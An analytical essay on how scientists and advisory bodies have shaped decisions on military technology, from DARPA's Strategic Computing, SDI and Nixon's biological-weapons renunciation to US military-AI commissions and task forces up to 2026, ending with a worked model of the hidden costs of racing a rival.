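Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing produced some useful advances, for instance in speech recognition and in computers that use many processors at once, but never the promised machine intelligence. DARPA quietly moved the money to high-performance computing, and Congress did not ask for an explanation. Their judgement carries some weight because DARPA commissioned the history but later withdrew its funding, so they no longer had a sponsor to please.

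DARPA spent about $1 billion over ten years on Strategic Computing, which was justified partly as a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. Japan spent about $400 million on that project. It ended in 1992, having missed many of its goals, and Japan then offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Some of DARPA's research was worth funding whatever Japan did. But to sell the programme as a race, Cooper had to promise specific machines by specific dates, and the researchers then spent time and money on demonstrations that they could have spent on the underlying problems.

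### Four Chinese scientists write to Deng Xiaoping

Physics Today's *The strategic offense initiative* recounts that in March 1983 Reagan announced a plan to defend the United States against nuclear missiles, partly because of recent experiments with beam weapons. The plan became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". It was aimed at the Soviet Union but also alarmed scientists in China.

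Ren Xinmin, a senior Chinese rocket engineer, told a symposium in Hebei province that China needed its own astronauts and space station, and that the gap with other space powers would widen if it delayed. China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei* places this appeal in the context of Star Wars, the US missile defence programme. In March 1986 four other scientists wrote directly to Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, asking for investment in strategically important technologies. Wang Ganchang had helped build China's nuclear weapons, Wang Daheng was an expert in optics, and Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun had worked on controlling and tracking satellites.

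Deng approved the idea two days after the date on the letter. It became the 863 Program, named after the year and month, March 1986. The government planned to spend about 10 billion yuan over 15 years on seven fields: biotechnology, space, information technology, lasers, automation, energy and new materials. Deng committed far more at the start than Roosevelt had after Einstein's letter.

SDI gave the four scientists a reason to ask for money immediately, much as Japan had given Kahn one, but they did not ask for a Chinese missile shield. The government's guidelines for the programme put civilian uses ahead of military ones, although several of the fields, such as lasers and space, could serve both. In both China and the United States, the money went to technologies the scientists already wanted to develop.

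SDI was probably only part of the reason. China's Ministry of Science and Technology, in *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, attributes the letter more broadly to "new technology revolution and competition". Europe and Japan had also started large research programmes, and Chinese leaders were already reforming the country's laboratories. China Daily and the ministry both speak for the Chinese state, which celebrates the letter for showing scientists' foresight and Deng's decisiveness. They are therefore unlikely to say much about officials who had similar ideas.

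Japan's Fifth Generation project also influenced China. The 863 Program's computing researchers first planned to follow its approach, then switched to parallel computers, which became the basis of China's supercomputer industry. The space research led to a human spaceflight programme, which put its first astronaut into orbit in 2003. By those measures the four men gave Deng good advice, and it didn't depend on SDI working. Advising him to copy SDI would have been much worse.

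### Soviet scientists and Star Wars

The Soviet Union had a stronger motive to copy SDI, and its weapons industry had plans ready. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, urged him in 1985 not to compete. Physics Today's *How Gorbachev and Velikhov slowed the nuclear arms race* (2009), which summarises an article by the journalist David Hoffman, explains that Velikhov had concluded from earlier research that Reagan's idea could not work. Soviet scientists knew the difficulties from years of trying to build laser weapons. Meanwhile, American physicists were arguing over whether the X-ray laser, one of SDI's proposed weapons, worked.

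Velikhov and his colleagues also argued that the Soviet Union could defeat a missile shield far more cheaply than the United States could build one. The Soviets could add warheads and decoys, or design missiles whose engines burned out before a laser could hit them. Each decoy might draw an interceptor costing many times as much. In that case, the Soviet Union could still retaliate even if SDI worked quite well, and it would not need a shield of its own.

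Paul Nitze, who had drafted much of the Gaither report, applied the same test from the American side. By 1985 he was advising the Reagan administration on arms control. He said a missile defence would be worth deploying only if extending it cost less than the weapons needed to overcome it, and no SDI design met this standard.

Velikhov's advice was more credible because it went against his professional interests. He had worked on lasers and plasmas, and a Soviet crash programme would have brought those fields a great deal of money. In Crawford and Sobel's model, too, an adviser known to favour large programmes tells the government more when he recommends a small one.

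The Soviet government only partly followed this advice. It approved a large package of research on missile defence and space weapons in 1985. In May 1987 it launched Polyus, an 80-tonne mock-up of an orbiting laser station, which failed to reach orbit. It also kept working on missiles that could get through a shield. If the Soviet response counts as restraint, that restraint included these missiles. An adviser who recommends a cheap countermeasure is still recommending more weapons, although they cost less and are less likely to provoke another round of building.

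It is also hard to say how much the scientists achieved. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, studied official Soviet documents and found no uniform Soviet view of SDI. The military, the defence industry and the political leadership all shaped policy in a complex process (Podvig (2013)). Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending, so Velikhov may have given him arguments for a decision he was already inclined to make, as Cherwell did for the British air force.

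Podvig (2017), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, finds that SDI was not a decisive factor in advancing arms control negotiations, although some Americans credit it with ending the Cold War by presenting the Soviet Union with a technological challenge it could not meet. In an earlier summary, he says that SDI seriously complicated the negotiations. For a time, Gorbachev refused to agree to missile cuts unless the United States limited SDI. Andrei Sakharov, who had returned to Moscow after years of internal exile, argued at a conference in February 1987 that Gorbachev should drop this condition, since the Soviet Union could overcome a shield anyway. Gorbachev did so for intermediate-range missiles two weeks later, and the two countries signed a treaty abolishing them that December. Other people had given Gorbachev the same advice, so his decision cannot be credited to Sakharov alone.

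### Nixon and biological weapons

By the late 1960s both superpowers had advanced biological weapons, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009). The US Army developed its weapons at Fort Detrick in Maryland and tested them in the open air in Utah.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, became the best-known scientific opponent of biological weapons. He has recalled that an officer at Fort Detrick told him in 1963 that germ weapons would be much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought their low cost was a reason not to develop them, because the United States could already destroy any enemy with nuclear weapons and would gain little, while its research would show poorer countries how to kill on a similar scale. He later helped organise a petition against biological weapons that more than 5,000 scientists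 signed.

The government began its own review in 1969. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* shows that Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for the review and that Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, recommended that Nixon order it. Kissinger knew Meselson from Harvard and consulted him after they ran into each other at an airport, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). A panel of the president's scientific advisers also recommended giving up the weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred to keep the option open, but they did not fight for it as hard as they would have for missiles or bombers.

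Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would stop developing and producing biological weapons, destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research. He did not mention toxins, which are poisons made by living things, and some officials wanted to keep them. In February 1970 he renounced those too, and Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits Meselson for that decision. This is more plausible than crediting Meselson for the whole policy, because the toxin question was narrow and technical, and few people in government had thought about it.

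Nixon also had political reasons. He was under heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam, and renouncing germ weapons was an easy way to look more reasonable. The National Security Archive notes that neither he nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs, so historians have no memoir account from either man to compare with the documents.

### Did the weapons have little military value?

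Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out that secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale. Supporters of Nixon's decision often said that the weapons were not much use in war, because they act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them. On the article's account, Nixon was sending other countries a misleading message when he suggested that the weapons weren't worth the effort.

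The trials remain hard to assess. In an email to Meselson, *nixon decision of 1969*, Hoffman (2010) recalls Meselson saying that nobody had released a proper account of them and that there were two versions, one being that they had succeeded. If they did succeed, the claim that the weapons didn't work was wrong, but Meselson's argument still holds. It depended on the United States already having nuclear weapons, and it becomes stronger if germs can kill millions, because the country then has even more reason not to teach others how to use them.

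### The secret Soviet programme

An American biologist had helped to bring about Nixon's decision to end the US biological weapons programme. That decision led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing or possessing these weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its own programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, contributed to the expansion by helping to persuade the leadership that it needed weapons based on the new genetics. In the early 1970s the government created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that concealed much of the work. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

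In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Meselson considered this explanation plausible for years, which suggests that advisers who favour restraint, like hawks, can be too slow to believe evidence against their view of a rival. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led the investigation that traced the deaths to a plume of spores from the plant.

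Soviet cheating is the strongest reason not to count 1969 as a plain success. The United States gave up its biological weapons, but the Soviet Union built far more. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too, so the announcement failed to reassure them.

The growth of the Soviet programme doesn't show that Nixon should have kept American germ weapons. The programme dated from the 1920s, and he had little reason to think that a larger American stockpile would have stopped it from growing. American nuclear weapons still gave Soviet leaders a reason not to attack the United States with germs, and the American decision gave most other countries less reason to start programmes of their own. The Soviet programme was dangerous, and an anthrax leak from it killed people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but American germ weapons would not have protected anyone from it.

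### What made restraint acceptable

Nixon and Gorbachev could both hold back without trusting the other side. Nixon's scientists told him that the United States would lose little by giving up germ weapons, even if the Soviet Union kept them. Velikhov told Gorbachev that a cheap countermeasure would keep the Soviet Union safe even if the United States went ahead with SDI. The General Advisory Committee made a similar case against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and lost. Unlike germ weapons, the hydrogen bomb had powerful supporters in Congress and the Pentagon.

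A weapon's low military value supports restraint more fully than a cheap counter does, because a government that doesn't need a weapon can stop making it. A government that relies on a cheap counter still has to build it and update it as the rival's weapon improves. The argument from a cheap counter also fails if the technology changes and defence becomes cheaper than attack.

Verification played little part in either decision. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, which made it easier both to negotiate and to break. By contrast, Velikhov arranged for American scientists to install seismometers near the main Soviet test site in 1986 to show that a nuclear test ban was practical. Seismometers can detect an underground explosion from hundreds of kilometres away, but a laboratory growing anthrax can look much like one making vaccines. Western governments began to learn the true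 size of the Soviet biological programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

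## Who has advised the United States on military AI since 2016?

Nearly all the boards and commissions that have advised the US government on military AI since 2016 have assumed that the armed forces need it, and have mostly considered how fast to get it and on what conditions. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the first two of these bodies. No official advisory body has argued that the country does not need military AI, as Matthew Meselson argued to American officials about germ weapons.

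### The Defense Innovation Board

Ash Carter, then defence secretary, set up the Defense Innovation Board in 2016 to bring ideas from the technology industry to the Pentagon. Eric Schmidt became the board's chair while he was still executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Other early members included LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, retired admiral William McRaven and astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson.

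The board asked early on for a Pentagon centre devoted to AI, and the department created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018. The board's request may have contributed to that decision, but Project Maven was already running by then, so officials had their own reasons to want such a centre.

The board's influence on ethics is much easier to trace. In 2018, the year in which Google employees protested against their company's work on Maven, the Pentagon asked the board to propose principles for its use of AI. The board approved five in October 2019:

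- **Responsible:** people exercise appropriate judgement and remain answerable for what the system does.
- **Equitable:** the department avoids unintended bias that would harm people.
- **Traceable:** its engineers understand how the system works and can audit it.
- **Reliable:** each system has a defined use, and testers check that it is safe and secure within that use.
- **Governable:** a person or an automatic mechanism can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

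Mark Esper, then defence secretary, adopted all five in February 2020, with some changes. The board had wanted the department to "avoid" unintended bias, but the department promised to "minimize" it. The department also kept the requirement for an off switch but removed the board's specific mention of systems that unintentionally escalate a conflict.

The Pentagon adopted an outside body's text as policy within four months, mostly unchanged. Few advisers can show such a direct effect. But the principles were easy to accept, since they came with no budget, deadline or penalty.

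### The members of the NSCAI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence authorisation act of August 2018. Congressional leaders chose twelve of its fifteen members, the defence secretary two and the commerce secretary one. Schmidt became chair, and Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary, became vice chair.

Four of the members worked for large cloud-computing companies. Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was a senior scientist at Microsoft, and Andrew Moore led AI work at Google's cloud division. Gilman Louie was a venture capitalist, and Chris Darby ran In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the intelligence agencies.

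Five came from universities and research institutes: José-Marie Griffiths of Dakota State University, Jason Matheny of Georgetown University, William Mark of SRI International, Kenneth Ford of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, and Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Mignon Clyburn had been a communications regulator and Katrina McFarland a Pentagon acquisition official.

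The NSCAI's members knew a great deal about AI, and several had run large organisations that used it. None was known mainly as an arms control specialist or a critic of military AI, and few were likely to argue for going slowly, although Congress could have appointed people who would.

Schmidt, Work and colleagues told two House committees in *Joint Written Testimony* (2021) that the commission had worked transparently. However, a privacy group had needed to sue for access to the commission's meetings and records.

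### What the NSCAI said about China

Schmidt and Work described China as an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications in their letter at the front of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report*. In their testimony, they and two other commissioners said China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade "if current trends do not change". They also warned that AI was widening a "window of vulnerability", a phrase that American hawks had used about Soviet missiles in the late 1970s.

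The forecast was more careful than the Gaither panel's claims about Soviet missiles. It was conditional, and it concerned a country whose companies and universities publish much of their work. But "leadership in AI" can mean better research, more commercial use or better weapons, and China could lead in one without the others. A defence committee most needed to know how well Chinese forces could use AI in a war, and neither the letter nor the testimony gave a measure of that.

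Schmidt and Work admitted that much remained to be learned about AI. They quoted Henry Kissinger's remark that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least, and used it to argue for deciding now. The argument is good for steps that are cheap or easy to reverse, but weaker for buying weapons, because a rival may respond before the government finds out it was wrong.

Some of the commission's advice would reduce the uncertainty. Schmidt and colleagues wanted the intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting scientific and technical intelligence, and to make more use of public information. The Killian panel gave similar advice in 1955, but it had to wait for a spy plane, whereas much of the evidence about Chinese AI was already public.

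### What the NSCAI wanted

The commission wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. For the Pentagon, this meant shared digital infrastructure, a workforce that understood the technology, and faster methods of buying, budgeting and oversight. The Pentagon would also retire weapons that did not suit warfare with AI. The commission left Pentagon leaders to set performance goals for readiness, so it chose a deadline before anyone had decided how to measure success. Observers could therefore disagree about whether a department that gave a chatbot to a million people had met the target.

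The commission asked Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies $2 billion in 2022. Schmidt and Work also suggested about $35 billion for making advanced chips in the United States. They called their proposed $40 billion for AI research a "modest down payment" and expected the government to spend hundreds of billions in the coming years. For comparison, they cited the $10 billion that Congress committed to interstate highways in 1956, or $96 billion in 2021 money.

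Congress had good reason to consider the chip proposal regardless of any lead China had in AI, because most of the world's most advanced chips came from a single plant in Taiwan, 110 miles from China. A blockade, an earthquake or a fire could have cut off the supply.

The commission opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons as neither feasible nor in America's interest. It argued that such weapons could comply with the laws of war if engineers designed and tested them properly and a human commander authorised their use. It expected the Pentagon's weapons reviews and "commitment to strong AI ethical principles" to ensure this. The Defense Innovation Board had written those principles under Schmidt.

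This confidence is hard to reconcile with the same testimony, in which the commissioners also asked the Pentagon to improve its testing as AI systems became more numerous and complex. If testing still needed work, the existing reviews could not guarantee that the weapons would be safe. The commissioners' argument about feasibility was stronger, because an inspector would struggle to tell whether a weapon waits for a human decision when that depends on its software.

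The commission did propose some limits. It wanted the United States to state publicly that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. It also wanted international standards for testing autonomous weapons, and talks with rivals about how AI could make a crisis more dangerous.

### What became of the NSCAI's advice

The commission sent Congress recommendations throughout its two years, so that legislators could put some into the annual defence act before the final report appeared. It also drafted bills for Congress and executive orders for the president. These drafts are good evidence of influence because a reader can compare them with the law.

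The number of recommendations that became law is harder to establish. In March 2021 the commissioners said only that Congress had adopted "a number of" them the previous year. Any later total depends on how one counts proposals that Congress passed in a weaker form or that several other groups had also made, so what happened to the main proposals is more informative.

| The NSCAI's proposal | What followed |
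|---|---|
| $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by 2026 | Spending was still only a few billion dollars a year in fiscal 2024 |
| About $35 billion for domestic chip-making | The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives |
| Export controls with allies on chip-making equipment | The United States tightened its controls in October 2022; Japan and the Netherlands added their own in 2023 |
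| A national research infrastructure for AI | The National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024 |
| A National Technology Foundation | Congress authorised a technology directorate inside the National Science Foundation instead |
| A technology council led by the vice president | President Joe Biden did not create one |
| A public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, with China and Russia asked to match it | The Pentagon stated the policy in 2022; Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed human control in November 2024 |

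The commission was only partly responsible for the items that succeeded. Car makers were short of chips in 2021, and chip companies lobbied for subsidies. Congress had also authorised a chip programme, but not funded it, before the final report came out.

The commission probably had more influence on export controls, partly because of Matheny. He was a commissioner who took a senior technology post in Biden's White House in 2021 and worked there while the government was developing its policy. But others in the government also favoured the controls, and his move into office doesn't prove that he caused any particular decision.

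The joint statement by Biden and Xi was the one important limit on the list that China also accepted. Neither side gave up much by agreeing to it, since neither was known to want machines that could launch nuclear weapons on their own. Nobody outside the two governments can check that they are keeping to the statement.

### The Special Competitive Studies Project

The NSCAI closed in October 2021. Schmidt then founded and funded a private organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to continue its work. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became the project's chief executive, and Work joined its board. The project's name refers to a study of American strategy that Kissinger directed for the Rockefeller family in the 1950s.

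The change let Schmidt and his colleagues choose their own questions and continue for as long as they had funding, whereas a commission has to answer the question Congress sets and then close. Like other think tanks, the project falls outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), but many readers will still associate its advice with a commission that Congress created.

The project certainly has access to officials. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, announced a major change in policy at the project's technology summit. He said that in some technologies the United States had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals, but now needed as large a lead as possible. The NSCAI had asked for a lead of at least two generations in chips, so the government was now aiming for more than Schmidt's commission had requested. The speech shows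 that Sullivan considered the project's audience important, but not that the project changed his mind.

### A "Manhattan Project-like" programme

Congress also created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which has reported since 2000 on how economic ties with China affect American security. Congressional leaders appoint its twelve members. The first recommendation in its November 2024 report to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task.

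The commission wanted Congress to fund the programme and let the government sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies the highest priority rating for defence orders, which would require manufacturers to fill those orders first.

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who was also an adviser to Palantir's chief executive, told Reuters that China was racing towards general AI and that the first countries to exploit a new technology had often shifted the balance of power. The commission's report described heavy Chinese investment in AI, chips and other technologies but, as the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out, did not establish that the Chinese government had a crash programme for general AI. A country can spend heavily on factory robots, surveillance and chatbots without such a programme.

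Comparison with the original Manhattan Project makes the proposal look weaker. Unlike the MAUD Committee in 1941, the 2024 commission had no agreed design and no estimate of the total cost. Private companies were already spending billions of dollars on the attempt, which was an advantage over the physicists of 1939 but also made it less obvious why the companies needed a government programme.

Critics had two main objections to the proposal. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI safety, argued that nobody knows how to control a system more capable than people, so whoever won the race would still lose. Schmidt made the second objection with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued that China would respond if the United States tried to build a decisive weapon, perhaps by sabotaging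 the project or escalating. Their position is hard to dismiss as opposition to military AI, since Schmidt had spent years urging the Pentagon to adopt it and Wang's company sold to the Pentagon.

Neither of the next two annual defence acts created the programme. Instead, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* required the defence secretary to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April 2026. Its members include the deputy defence secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-ranking officers of the armed services. These officials have no outside employer to please, but each service has a budget to defend, as the Air Force did when it estimated how many missiles the Soviets had.

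The commission's comparison to the Manhattan Project caught on more than its proposal did. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research at government laboratories, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. He may have taken the comparison from the commission, but politicians had used it for large research programmes for decades.

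### The Pentagon's new innovation board

Emil Michael merged the Defense Innovation Board with the Defense Science Board to form the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, which had 33 members by June 2026, as Edwards reported. Its chair is Milan Nikolich, a national security specialist at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

The board has plenty of relevant experience. Victoria Coleman and Steven Walker each ran DARPA, James Geurts and Bruce Jette bought weapons for the navy and the army, and Shaun Maguire is a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia. Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, who dissented from the Defense Science Board's report on Strategic Computing, had similar expertise, so such a board can contain sceptics. The government is more likely to hear their doubts if it asks a question that lets them object.

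AI is only part of the board's early work. Its first tasks include reviewing the missile test site at Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, as Congress required, and finding ways to deliver software faster across the department. Faster delivery would affect most military AI, but the board is too new for anyone to credit it with a policy change.

Michael's position will make it harder to tell how much credit the board deserves for later decisions. He established the board, oversees the Pentagon's research and is also a vice chair of Trump's AI task force. If the board recommends something he already wants to do and he then does it, its advice will appear to have worked even if it changed nothing.

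### The Defense Policy Board

Defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Defense Policy Board on 29 June 2026, according to *Pete Hegseth Unveils New Defense Policy Board Members* (Jamison, 2026). Robert Lighthizer, who ran trade policy in Trump's first term, chairs the board. Former senator Norm Coleman is vice chair, and there are thirteen other members.

sUAS News lists fifteen members of the board, including Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm has invested in Pentagon contractors; Blake Masters, another technology investor; Michael Pillsbury, a longtime China analyst; and Chas Richard, a retired admiral who commanded American nuclear forces. None is known mainly for AI research, but this matters less than it would on a technical panel because the board advises on strategy and policy.

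Hegseth had dismissed the board's previous members in April 2025 after a 45-day review of the Pentagon's advisory committees. According to TAG24's *Hegseth launches revamped Defense Policy Board after firing original members*, he said he would approve their replacements himself. He re-established the board that August but did not announce its members until June 2026. In the meantime, the Pentagon issued its January 2026 AI strategy and made the Maven Smart System a programme of record. The new members cannot have shaped either decision as a board, though Andreessen or others may have given advice privately.

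*China hawks, tech investors and former lawmakers*, an article The Lion republished from the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, approvingly describes the board as full of China hawks. A defence official told the foundation that members would regularly meet senior officials, including Hegseth, and that the department wanted their views on how to carry out Trump's agenda. An adviser with that task can suggest better ways to pursue a policy but has less room to question whether the policy is wise.

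If the members are as alike as the foundation suggests, Krishna and Morgan's result applies, and fifteen hawks may tell Hegseth no more than the most moderate of them would alone. But people who are hostile to China can still disagree about military AI. A member could fear China and still want a weapon tested for longer, especially one who has been responsible for nuclear forces. The public would need to see the board's advice to know whether its members disagree in this way. Their regular access to Hegseth shows only that they have the opportunity to influence him.

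### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force on AI on 4 October 2026, shortly after executives of leading AI companies had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. He called it the Super Intelligence Force, because he prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its four leaders:

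- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chair.
- Emil Michael of the Pentagon is a vice chair.
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is a vice chair.
- Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management and a former partner at Andreessen's firm, is a vice chair.

Clayton is a lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. He has spoken of developing rules for AI through dialogue with companies and has cited risk management in finance as a model. He also justifies the task force by pointing to rivals. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that he told The Wall Street Journal "the risk of not being first is high" because adversaries would pose greater dangers if they got there first. He gave no evidence with the claim, although he oversees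 the agencies that would know how far adversaries have got.

Unlike the NSCAI, the task force consists mainly of people who already hold power. Its wider membership reportedly includes Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. It reports to Trump and Wiles, so Wiles would receive advice from a group she belongs to. Its recommendations may become policy quickly, but they give Trump little that his officials could not have told him separately.

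Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former chief adviser on AI, also take part, though neither is on the government's regular staff. The Wall Street Journal describes them as external participants rather than members, a distinction that may be enough to keep the group outside FACA.

The task force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, similarly complained that it lacked a lasting strategy with congressional authorisation. However, its leaders have powers of their own. Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission, which Ferguson runs, or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing.

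### What the task force has done so far

The task force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it has 120 days from that date to settle how the government should handle AI, so its deadline is about 12 February 2027. Officials may extend the task force's work or transfer it to an agency.

The task force has asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs, to study the risks. Sacks will lead the study himself, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and the control of AI models. None of these topics directly covers how American forces use AI to choose targets, although the Pentagon's technology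 chief is helping to run the task force. The task force's larger charter also covers civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

Michael leads a committee on how AI companies report incidents to the government. In one such incident over the summer, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, but two days later Clayton said it was considering whether to make reporting mandatory. So it could still recommend a constraint on AI companies, even though its leaders first emphasized the need to stay ahead.

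The task force's one concrete result by December was a set of safety commitments from AI companies. It met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of their models by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date.

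The task force was responsible for those dates, but the accord already included the idea of outside audits. The arrangement is still voluntary, and it concerns the companies' conduct rather than the Pentagon's.

The Justice Department's own AI task force did not result from Clayton's group, though it is the department's main contact with that group. The department announced the task force on 5 November, but National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* dates the memorandum that created it to 13 October, two days before Clayton's group first met.

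## Which costs and risks does the case for speed leave out?

Advisers who urge a government to move fast on military AI usually weigh a programme's price against the danger of letting a rival get ahead. Jay Clayton mentioned only the danger when he justified the Super Intelligence Force, which he chairs. He may be right about the danger, but racing has drawbacks beyond the programme's price. Delay has drawbacks too, which critics of speed sometimes forget.

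### The missing costs

The most important omission is the rival's response. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used electronic sensors to find enemy forces, and General William Westmoreland, its chief of staff, thought the technology might prove as revolutionary as the helicopter or the tank. Abou-Elias and Hartung write in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* that the Viet Cong developed fairly simple countermeasures and the sensors did not change the course of the war. Both authors work at the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint.

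A rival can also respond by dropping its own safeguards. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that when countries give up safety oversight to get ahead, they all become less safe and none stays ahead for long. He cites a performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But advocates of speed worry about close rivals, so the figure supports his conclusion only if being slightly behind does little harm.

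Accidents are easy to leave out because serious ones are rare, so an adviser who ignores the risk will look right in most years. But if a programme has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss 100 times its annual budget, the expected annual loss equals that budget.

The upkeep of AI software begins after the decision to adopt it, when the adviser may have moved on. The software needs monitoring, security fixes and trained users, and testers have to check it again whenever the supplier changes the model. In 2022, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined nine of the Pentagon's AI strategies and plans. It found that they did not fully describe the resources, investments and risks, as MeriTalk reported. GAO later judged that the Pentagon's 2023 strategy met the intent of its recommendation.

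Advisers also tend to assume that a new weapon will perform as promised. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon and its contractors claimed that laser-guided bombs could destroy one target with one bomb. GAO found that the air campaign had not demonstrated this. Abou-Elias and Hartung report that destroying the average target took 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones. Crews may hit a target again to be sure of it, so this average doesn't measure the accuracy of a single guided bomb, but it does show that the results fell far short of the sales claim.

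Much of the harm falls on people who have no part in the decision, including civilians near a target, soldiers who have to rely on the system, and allies. In 1957, for example, John Foster Dulles warned that America's European allies would have no fallout shelters.

Advisers often treat uncertainty about a rival differently from uncertainty about their own programme. The Gaither panel lacked solid facts about Soviet missiles and assumed there would soon be many. It also recommended spending on missile defence, although nobody had yet shown that it could work. An adviser can defend either judgement as prudent or practical, but an adviser who makes both treats every doubt as a reason to spend more.

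### How much the omissions can matter

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that falling behind a rival who is racing would mean a loss of 100 for a country, counting both money and security. Racing prevents this but brings a loss of 20, plus an expected loss of 10 from accidents caused by haste. If the rival is not racing, there is a 50% chance that the country's own programme will provoke it into starting, which would mean a loss of 40.

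Let *p* be the chance that the rival is already racing. The expected loss from holding back is then 100*p*. An adviser who counts only the price of the programme compares this loss with 20, so he recommends racing once *p* passes 20%.

With everything included, the expected cost of racing is:

20 + 10 + (1 − *p*) × 0.5 × 40 = 50 − 20*p*

Racing pays if 100*p* is greater than 50 − 20*p*, which means that *p* has to be above about 42%.

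| Chance that the rival is racing | Cost of holding back | Cost of racing, programme only | Cost of racing, everything included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 48 |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 46 |
| 30% | 30 | 20 | 44 |
| 42% | 42 | 20 | about 42 |
| 60% | 60 | 20 | 38 |

When *p* is 30%, an adviser who counts only the programme's cost thinks racing saves 10, but it loses 14 once accidents and the risk of provoking the rival are included. Accidents alone raise the threshold for racing from 20% to 30%, and the risk of provocation accounts for the rest of the increase. The full cost of racing falls as *p* rises, because a country cannot provoke a rival that is already racing.

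Above 42%, racing comes out better in both accounts, so counting every cost does not always favour restraint. The threshold drops to about 23% if falling behind is a loss of 200 instead of 100. Someone who expects defeat to be catastrophic can therefore include all the costs and still favour racing on fairly weak evidence about the rival.

So far, the programme in the example has been certain to work. If it has only an even chance of working, and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to about 71%.

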